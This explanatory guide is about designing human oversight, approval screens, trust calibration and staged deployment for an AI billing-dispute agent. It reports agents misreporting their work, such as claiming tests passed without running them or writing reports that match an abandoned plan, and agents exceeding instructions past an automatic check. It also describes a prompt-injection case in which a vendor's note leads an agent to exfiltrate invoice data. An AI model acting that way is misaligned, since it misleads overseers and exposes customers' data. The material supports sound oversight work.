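Software limits can stop an agent from issuing a $900 credit for a $90 charge, but they can't determine whether a salesperson promised a customer a discount. Somebody has to judge cases like that, so the firm needs an *oversight policy*, a rule that specifies which of the agent's results or actions go to a person, and when.

With the embedded assistant, accepting a suggestion is itself the approval. If the representative ignores a draft, nothing happens. She already has the case open and needs to understand only one application. A separate approval prompt would only add a click.

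The dispute agent is harder to oversee because one request can require many actions. The $90 dispute takes six operations in four systems, and longer tasks take dozens. The approver also may not know every system. For example, a representative can judge whether a refund is fair but may not know that crediting a March invoice changes a tax return the accounts team has already filed.

### Five oversight policies

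The table shows how five policies would work for the firm's 50 disputes a day (all figures are illustrative).

| Policy | What people do each day | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Answer 300 prompts | People stop reading the prompts | Rare work in which any step could do serious harm |
| Approve by type or amount | Answer 100 prompts if every credit and email needs approval, or 5 if only credits over $200 do | A harmful action can look like a harmless one | Actions whose risk is visible in the request |
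| Approve a plan | Read 50 plans | The plan comes before the evidence | Long tasks with predictable steps |
| Review finished results by confidence | Check the results the agent is least sure of | Confident mistakes get through | Work that stays a draft until someone has checked it |
| Sample afterwards | Check 5 finished disputes | The harm has already happened | Frequent actions that the firm can reverse |

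Requiring a person to approve every action wastes most of that person's attention. At 20 seconds each, 300 prompts a day take 100 minutes, and most of them are just requests to look something up.

Approving actions by type fixes that. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, lets a coding agent work without approval prompts but reviews its output by hand when the work affects other teams. OpenAI wants an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The dispute agent does all three in a typical dispute, so it would save little work if a person had to do every check. But the billing system can compare a credit with an invoice automatically, which leaves people free for questions that code can't answer.

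An action's type isn't always enough to judge its risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and nothing in the request shows where the file's contents came from.

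People seem to read plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though part of that gap may be because plans deserve rejection more often. In a billing dispute, a plan also gives the reviewer little to judge, since the agent doesn't know whether a credit is due until it has read the invoices, so a checkpoint partway through would help. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

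Rules that people write in advance can work less well than asking them to approve each action. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model. A firm should therefore test its approval rules on past disputes before relying on them.

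Sampling is more useful for estimating how often errors occur than for catching them. If 2% of the firm's 1,000 monthly disputes end wrongly, there are 20 errors a month. Checking 5 disputes a day covers 100 a month, so it would find about two of the 20 errors.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it earlier reported 93%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have switched to a mode that skips prompts or turned off prompts for shell commands, so many clearly find the prompts a nuisance.

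Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

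The testers refused six commands that had got past the automatic check. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943 commands, barely more than the check alone. Anthropic sells the product with the automatic check, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The testers had none of their own projects at stake, so developers protecting their own work might do better, but they would have to do far better to change the conclusion.

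Reviewing finished work is also unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the visible checks. Participants were warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

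A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task that had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Skill in Python, the language used in the study, helped people fix hidden defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. This suggests that a reviewer who knows invoices would be a better choice for billing disputes than one who knows the agent.

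### Choosing a policy with READY

If reviewers' attention is scarce, the firm should spend it on the disputes the agent is most likely to get wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to find the smallest amount of review that makes an agent reliable enough. They work at Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, and READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. For the dispute agent, the procedure would go as follows:

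1. **Define success.** A dispute might count only if it passes every check on the credit, the reply and the other accounts.
2. **Run the agent on representative cases.** For each one, record whether it succeeded and how confident the agent said it was.
3. **Choose the cheapest policy that meets the reliability target**, using only half of the cases. Each candidate policy accepts results above some level of confidence and sends the rest to a person.
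4. **Freeze the policy**, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing how it does on new cases.
5. **Confirm it on the other half.** The policy qualifies only if a cautious estimate of its reliability, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, still meets the target.

The reliability in steps 3 and 5 belongs to the agent and its reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted results + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

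R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The cost of a case is the cost of running the agent, k, plus the share reviewed times the cost of a review, r:

C = k + (1 − c) × r

If π stands for a policy and Y for the target, READY chooses

π* = arg min C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y

which means the cheapest policy whose reliability is at least Y. When every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews.

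#### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They set a target of 76% and assumed reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without review. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the development cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong, so the answers it kept were more often right. Working back from the published results gives:

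Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 85.6%

GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.90 ≈ 82.8%

At those shares, the firm's 1,000 disputes a month would require 392 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5. At ten minutes each, the 96 fewer reviews would save 16 hours a month. These figures are only illustrative, because the shares come from medical records and the firm's own would differ.

Both systems ended up well above the 76% target, partly because Chatrath and colleagues aimed for 81% when choosing each policy, to allow for luck in the development cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and 46% without it. Another reason is that a model may use only a few levels of confidence, so the threshold can move only in large steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave just five different values and could qualify only by sending every case to a person.

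These steps can distort comparisons between systems. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen's review rate was 61.9% and MiniMax's was 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A firm choosing between two models should compare them at several targets.

GLM-5.2 shows why the last step matters. With only 10.9% of cases going to review, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the cautious estimate, 72.5%, was below it.

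### How good the reviewers have to be

The study's results depend heavily on the 90% figure, which is an assumption, since no clinician reviewed anything in the study. The table applies the study's figures under other assumptions to the firm's 1,000 disputes, again at ten minutes per review.

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Reviews with Sonnet 5 | Reviews with GPT-5.4 | Hours saved by choosing Sonnet 5 |
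|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 416 | 688 | 45 |
| 85% | 296 | 499 | 34 |
| 90% | 296 | 392 | 16 |
| 95% | 256 | 293 | 6 |
| 100% | 256 | 272 | 3 |

How well an agent's confidence predicts its errors matters more when reviewers are weaker. With perfect reviewers, the two systems need almost the same amount of review.

Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest reviewer success at which each chosen policy would still qualify. It is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Real reviewers could fall between the two. Suppose the agent is right in half of the disputes it sends for review. If reviewers leave those alone and correct 39% of the others, the rate at which people fixed hidden defects in the programming study, their success rate is:

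0.5 + 0.5 × 0.39 ≈ 70%

That would be enough for Sonnet 5's policy but not for GPT-5.4's. If reviewers approved everything by habit, both systems would return to around 73%, below the target.

The firm should therefore test its reviewers as well as its agent. It could give them closed disputes whose correct outcome it knows, with some errors planted among them, and use the result in the formula instead of the 90%.

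The assumption also limits the combined accuracy of kept and reviewed results to 90%, because the results that the systems kept were right less than 90% of the time at every threshold. The 76% target is low for billing, since it allows 240 wrong outcomes in 1,000 disputes. To reach 95%, the firm would need better reviewers, a better agent or an easier set of disputes.

READY normally counts all failures equally, so sending an email late weighs as much as sending another customer's history to a stranger. It allows for an extra limit on severe failures, but the clinical study didn't use one. The study also tested only reviews done after the agent had finished. The dispute agent's work could be reviewed that way if it prepares credits and replies without committing them. A hostile email might raise the agent's stated confidence, so high confidence should never exempt a credit from billing's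 limits.

### Fewer prompts and more automatic checks

Commercial agents currently give users poor options for approving actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and compared them with commercial agents. It found that the only alternative commercial agents tend to offer to constant requests for approval is an AI check, which users can't always control.

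Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. For riskier actions, such as running commands or using outside services, a second model checks whether the user authorised the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person decides instead.

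In Anthropic's tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

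A check can also track where data came from, as FIDES does. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, which can detect that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. For one agent, using the monitor to block actions cut the attacked runs that ended in a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Both agents in the test were small models, and the monitor had a complete record of their actions, which many business systems don't provide.

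The dispute agent has less need for a second model than a coding agent does, because billing rules already check its routine credits. For example, if 35 of the day's 50 disputes are routine and only the rest go to a representative, people would make 15 decisions a day instead of answering 300 prompts. They could also check a sample of the routine disputes afterwards.

The firm should be slow to drop an approval prompt just because people always say yes. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

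Asking less often won't be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### What an approval screen must show

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom used one screen for 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
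|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen's advantage over the log is less certain. It was 7.9 points after adjustment, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point advantage to a 3.8-point disadvantage. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the last screen. People who rarely see a bad request would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

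A clearer display can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a display that listed a task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one marked as met. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement could get a tick because the agent wrongly thought it was met.

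The facts on an approval screen should therefore come from the systems themselves. OpenAI says reviewers need the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and that the name of a familiar service is not enough. Salerno and colleagues add that the screen should make clear whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose a customer says a salesperson promised her half off a $900 invoice. The representative's screen might show:

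| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule that applies | "Discounts require written evidence" |
| The exact action | Credit $450 to the March invoice and send the attached letter to the address on the account |
| The combined effect | This is the account's third credit this year, so automatic renewal will stop |
| The evidence | The salesperson's email and the invoice, opened directly from each system |
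| What is missing | The agent couldn't open the signed contract |
| Whether it can be undone | Staff can cancel the credit until tomorrow morning, but nobody can recall the letter |

Putting the credit and the letter on one screen lets the representative judge the whole outcome in one review. The line about renewal contains a billing detail she might not know, and if she can't judge it, she can pass the case to someone in accounts.

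She also needs more than one way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. If she can only answer "No", the agent may respond by proposing a $400 credit when she meant that the customer should get nothing.

An embedded assistant needs much less, because the draft already shows what the customer will read. The most useful addition is a link from each factual claim to the case note or article behind it, so the representative can spot unsupported claims.

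## Giving users grounds to trust the agent

Linking each claim to its source helps a representative judge a single draft. Over weeks of judging drafts, she also forms a general opinion of the AI, which affects how closely she reads the next draft or approval screen. The firm needs that opinion to be accurate, even if that means she trusts the AI less.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of the subject, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because she has no time to switch it on. *Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do, and it helps people rely on the system only as far as its reliability justifies.

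In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is using it too little. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

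A representative can make both mistakes with the same agent, even if she knows its overall success rate. Suppose the dispute agent handles 700 routine disputes a month and gets 96% right, and 300 unusual ones and gets 76% right (illustrative figures):

0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 76% = 90%

If she treats every result as 90% reliable, she will check routine credits too much and unusual ones too little. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that varies with what the system is doing. The firm can encourage this by giving her the rate for each kind of credit instead of the average.

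Under-use is common in offices. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a randomised trial, found that an average of 38% of workers given a licence for Microsoft's assistant used it in any given week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), another randomised trial, reports that 1.6% of workers with licences used Copilot every week and 10% never used it. These figures don't measure distrust, since some workers may have had little use for the tool. Copilot has also improved since then. The figures also don't show whether users relied on Copilot too much, because the first trial didn't observe work quality.

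### What users say and what they do

Surveys are the cheapest way to measure trust, but their results are hard to interpret. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed administrative and scientific staff who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, and both groups consistently rated the potential harm from incorrect output as low. The survey can't show whether they trusted Copilot a great deal or had good routines for catching its mistakes.

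Behaviour is better evidence, but each kind is ambiguous on its own. A representative may accept a draft with or without checking it, and may edit one to fix an error or only to change a word she dislikes. She may open a source out of doubt or out of habit, and may interrupt an agent because it is wrong or because it is slow. Undoing an action is a clearer sign that something went wrong, but people only undo the errors they notice.

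The firm can resolve much of this ambiguity if it knows which results were right. It could use the closed disputes with planted errors that it uses to test reviewers, and count acceptances separately for correct and incorrect results. Two representatives might score as follows (illustrative figures):

| | Representative A | Representative B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted | 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
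| Wrong results accepted | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All results accepted | 97% | 80% |

A accepts nearly everything, while B's reliance depends on whether the agent is right. B's caution leads to eight more unnecessary refusals but prevents twelve more errors. A dashboard that showed only the bottom row would make it look as if A trusts the agent and B resists it.

The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were highly confident about defects they had missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. Sixteen of them caught one hidden defect and missed another, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because people use the scale differently.

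Counting clicks and keystrokes would have been misleading. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. The study covers only programming, but a firm that measures representatives by their on-screen activity could be misled in the same way.

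### How experienced users supervise an agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), the largest study of how supervision changes with experience, analysed the use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

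Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but many interruptions have other causes. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

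The study also can't show that experienced users catch more errors. These users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Approval was the default setting, so some of the change may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over from software, where people can test and compare results before releasing them. The dispute agent's work is harder to undo. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its wider business customers appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The dispute agent sends such an email in every dispute it settles. In the $90 case, that email is one of six operations, or about 17%. A representative who waits until something looks wrong may therefore intervene too late.

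An agent can also invite supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The dispute agent could ask questions too, but at 2 a.m. it would have to leave the case unfinished until a representative arrived to answer.

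### When the sources disagree

Someone using an embedded assistant can often judge its suggestion immediately. For example, a representative will probably notice if a draft gets the product's name wrong.

When an agent works across several sources, a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people at a large technology company who had experience with agents. They asked them to use a web agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

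Cases are harder for the firm's representatives when records in two systems conflict. Suppose the customer who paid $90 twice in March has two subscriptions. Billing charged her for both, but customer records include a note dated 20 February that she cancelled the second. The agent prepares a credit for a representative to approve. The table shows two ways the agent could present the case.

| | Answer that hides the conflict | Answer that shows it |
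|---|---|---|
| Finding | "We charged the customer twice in March. She is owed $90." | "Billing and customer records disagree about whether the second subscription was active in March." |
| Evidence | "Checked billing and customer records." | The two March invoices and the note of 20 February, each with a link |
| Missing | Nothing listed | "I found no cancellation request in the disputes mailbox." |
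| Actions | "Credit ready for approval." | "I have posted no credit and sent no email. The second subscription is still active." |
| Decision for the representative | Approve or reject $90 | Decide whether the cancellation is valid. If it is, credit $90 and have someone stop the subscription |

The first answer may well have the right amount, but it gives the representative no reason to look further. If the representative approves the refund and does nothing else, billing will charge the customer for the second subscription again in April. If the note is a mistake, the firm will have refunded a service she was still using.

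The firm has to set rules for which system to rely on for each kind of fact, and the agent should report any conflict those rules don't resolve. Relying on billing for everything would not help, because although billing is the system of record for charges, it may still show a cancelled subscription as active if nobody passed on the cancellation.

### Choosing an interface

Adobe's *Designing trust for agentic AI in enterprise software* describes how its designers match the interface to the task. A small prompt bar suits quick requests, a larger canvas suits multi-step work that users want to inspect, and an immersive workspace suits open-ended strategy. As financial or legal risk rises, users expect previews and a way to override the AI. Adobe says this comes from user research but gives no figures, so its account offers useful ideas but doesn't show that they work.

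Seven common patterns would look different in the firm's two forms of AI:

| Pattern | Embedded assistant | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestion | A draft beside the customer's message | A draft reply, once the facts are settled |
| Source for each claim | A link to the case note or article | A link to the exact invoice, note or policy clause |
| Visible plan | Rarely needed | Useful for unusual disputes, with any changes marked |
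| Stated uncertainty | A mark beside a doubtful sentence | The success rate on similar past disputes |
| Record of actions by system | The existing case history | One list built from all four systems' logs |
| Undo | Discard the draft | Cancel the pending credit, with a warning that the email has gone |
| What the agent didn't do | "No refund issued" | Missing evidence, skipped steps and unfinished changes |

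Inline suggestions suit the assistant because the evidence and the suggestion are on one screen. The Copilot trials show how often people use such an assistant but not how well they judge its suggestions. Showing the dispute agent's findings inline would be risky because most of the evidence would be off screen.

### Sources and plans

Links to sources help only if people open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), an experiment with a chatbot, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42.1%) checked at least one. People who checked more gave the answers lower trust ratings, possibly because doubt made them check. Some citations were random, and these did not raise trust among people who checked them. Those people rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

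Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of presenting an agent's finished work to 12 people. The table covers only cases where the agent's answer was wrong.

| Design | Judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 427 s |
| Short account with citations | 12 of 23 | 294 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 542 s |

The designs used different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made it easy to think so, because a sensible sequence of steps can include one that was done badly.

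They then built the list of requirements into a fuller display and tested it on 12 other people. This was the display with green ticks, which made people more confident in wrong answers without clearly improving their accuracy. It may have helped people reject wrong answers faster. Correct rejections took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the old display, but the study was too small to be sure of the difference. For the dispute agent, a list of requirements could save reviewers time, but the firm shouldn't expect it to help them catch more errors.

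Visible plans have a similar weakness. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a finding by He and others that involving users in planning doesn't produce appropriate trust. Plans still help users steer the agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervise agents before, during and after the work, partly by planning with them. A representative could likewise use a plan to tell the agent about a contract it should read, but her agreement to the plan is no reason to trust the result.

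Agents also depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions. In the 2,646 with both a plan and a record of actions, agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The more an agent's actions differed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. This doesn't show that agents intend to mislead, and sessions that departed from the plan were no more likely to need human correction. But a reader who has seen the plan may find the report convincing because it matches the plan.

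### Stated uncertainty

An agent's stated confidence is often wrong, and the error varies with the model and the subject. In *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026), larger models such as GPT-OSS 20B were consistently overconfident, while smaller ones such as Llama 3 8B tended to be underconfident or varied by subject. Even the larger models are small by current standards, so the direction of the error may differ for newer ones.

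TrustBench corrects for this by measuring how often answers at each confidence level are right, for each model and subject. The firm could do the same with its closed disputes. For example, if the agent reported 95% confidence in 200 of them and got 164 right, the screen should show 82% (164 ÷ 200). TrustBench's test didn't involve users, so it doesn't show whether people rely on an agent more sensibly when they see a corrected number.

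Warnings can also cause under-use. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose 20 of the firm's 1,000 monthly disputes involve a real conflict between systems. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 (illustrative figures):

correct warnings: 20 × 0.95 = 19

false warnings: 980 × 0.05 = 49

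Only 19 of the 68 warnings, or 28%, would be correct, and representatives would soon learn to dismiss them. A general message that the answer "may contain errors" gives representatives nothing to check. A warning that names the conflict and links to both records would take seconds to check, so people might tolerate more false warnings.

### Records, undo and what the agent left out

An agent's summary of its own work leaves out most of what it did. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents performed a median of 59 actions and wrote reports with a median of four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a complete report would be as long as the log, but readers can't reconstruct the work from the summary. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an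 incomplete report isn't a useful warning sign.

Agents also sometimes reported results without taking the action that would produce them. One reported that all the tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Agents in AutomationBench often made similar claims when they failed. The developers' sessions all involved coding, but for any agent, software should build the record from the systems' own logs and link each claimed result to the entry that confirms it.

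Microsoft's *Scaling AI with purpose* says that audit trails and activity logs build trust, but offers no data. A raw log could overwhelm a representative, as the full list of steps overwhelmed many participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends showing a completed unit of work as a single set of changes, so that users can judge related actions together. For a billing dispute, this set could be four lines, one for each system, with a link to the full log.

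Undo matters most when people discover errors late, but it helps only if they discover them. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argues that users can intervene in time only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and can control it.

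Undo can work as people expect within one application, where discarding a draft leaves no trace, but a single "Undo" button across several systems would be misleading. It could cancel the dispute agent's pending credit but not the email promising the customer $90. For any action the firm can't reverse, the screen should offer to draft a correction.

It helps when an agent states what it didn't do, because people find this hard to spot for themselves. Participants in the comparison of three designs wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One preferred the list of requirements because the other designs gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any". The later display therefore marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. In the aquarium task, an "unknown" beside the youth price would have shown people exactly what to check.

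Agents rarely report what they haven't done. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from reports, only 1,075, or about 5%, did this. The harness can produce part of the list of omitted steps without using the model, by comparing the steps a dispute requires with the systems' logs. If no log entry shows that the agent opened the contract, the harness displays that on the screen.

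Comparing logs won't reveal decisions such as treating the February note as proof of cancellation. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for such decisions and the evidence behind them. These decisions include assumptions the agent made where its instructions were incomplete. Until the firm has tested such a monitor on its own disputes, an empty list of assumptions should read "none reported" rather than "none made".

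## Monitoring the agent, stopping it and extending its authority

A representative sees one dispute at a time, so she can't tell whether the agent made more mistakes this month than last. The firm has to track mistakes over time, because the trend determines how much the agent may do without her.

### Four stages of release

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to deploy agents in stages and to reduce an agent's autonomy if it fails (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). The dispute agent could be deployed in four stages.

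| Stage | What happens with the $90 dispute | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Run without effect | The agent works out a credit and a reply that representatives don't see | Its results are right on enough disputes, including ones where no credit is due |
| Suggest | The representative sees the proposal and does the work herself | She rejects wrong proposals that the firm has planted |
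| Act with approval | The agent posts the credit and sends the reply once she approves | Reviewers catch planted errors, the log is complete and staff have practised stopping the agent |
| Act within limits | The agent settles routine disputes alone and refers the rest | Later checks must keep confirming the error rate |

In the first stage, representatives settle disputes as usual while the agent works on the same cases with read-only access. Where the results differ, another person should judge them without knowing whose is whose, because representatives make mistakes too. Suppose the results differ in 24 of 300 disputes, with the agent wrong in 15 and the representative wrong in 9. The agent's error rate is then at least 15 ÷ 300 = 5%, and the representatives' is at least 9 ÷ 300 = 3%. These are minimums because nobody checked the 276 disputes where the results agreed, and in some of those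 both may have made the same mistake.

Some problems don't show up at this stage. The agent's credits never reach billing, so they can't set off an automatic rule, and no customer replies to its letters.

As with the hostile emails, 300 disputes without a serious error suggest a serious-error rate below about 1%, and 3,000 suggest a rate below about 0.1%. The firm would need six working days to collect the first sample and three months to collect the second. Rare kinds of dispute take longer. If customers mention a promised discount three times a day, collecting 300 such cases takes 100 working days. The firm should therefore extend the agent's authority one kind of dispute at a time, so duplicate charges may reach the fourth stage while promised discounts are still at the second.

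Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives similar advice after interviewing 154 executives. It recommends treating an agent's early period "like probation for a new hire" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). AWS also warns against slow reviews, because some teams stop asking for approval if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

An embedded assistant can start at the second stage after a few days of unseen drafts, and it can stay there for good.

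### Changes that send the agent back

Unlike a new hire, an agent can in effect become a different worker with the same name and permissions when a vendor replaces its model. OpenAI recommends a new security review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment.

| Change | What could go wrong | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It makes different mistakes, and a confidence threshold chosen with READY no longer fits | Run without effect, with every test repeated |
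| New tool | It combines badly with an existing tool | Approval, for disputes that use the tool |
| Changed connector | A field changes meaning, such as a price that now includes tax | Approval, until the tests on that system pass |
| Wider data | The agent reveals something it couldn't read before | Run without effect, for disputes that use the new data |

To introduce a new model without interrupting the work, the firm can let the old version keep settling disputes while the new one runs beside it without its decisions taking effect. The firm should keep the old version available for as long as the vendor allows, in case the new one does badly. With an embedded assistant, the application's vendor may change the model without asking, so the firm should regularly rerun a small set of test drafts.

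### What the log must hold

To reconstruct a dispute, an investigator needs to know who requested the work, which agent did it, what the task was, which permission the agent used, what it asked each system to do, and what changed. The log entries also need a shared identifier. The times in this log of the $90 dispute are illustrative, and every line would also include the representative's name, the agent's name and the dispute number, 4471.

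| Time | System | Permission | Tool call | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | Email | Read the disputes mailbox | Open the complaint | None |
| 14:02 | Customer records | Read this account | Find the account | None |
| 14:04 | Billing | Read this account's invoices | List the March invoices | None |
| 14:05 | Shared documents | Read the refund policy | Open the policy, version 7 | None |
| 14:07 | Billing | Post a credit to this account | Credit $90 to the second invoice | Credit pending until morning |
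| 14:08 | Email | Reply to the address on the account | Send the standard letter | Letter sent |

The log should include the policy's version number because somebody may edit the policy before the investigation. It should also include approvals and refusals, such as billing's refusal of a $900 credit, which doesn't appear in the final data.

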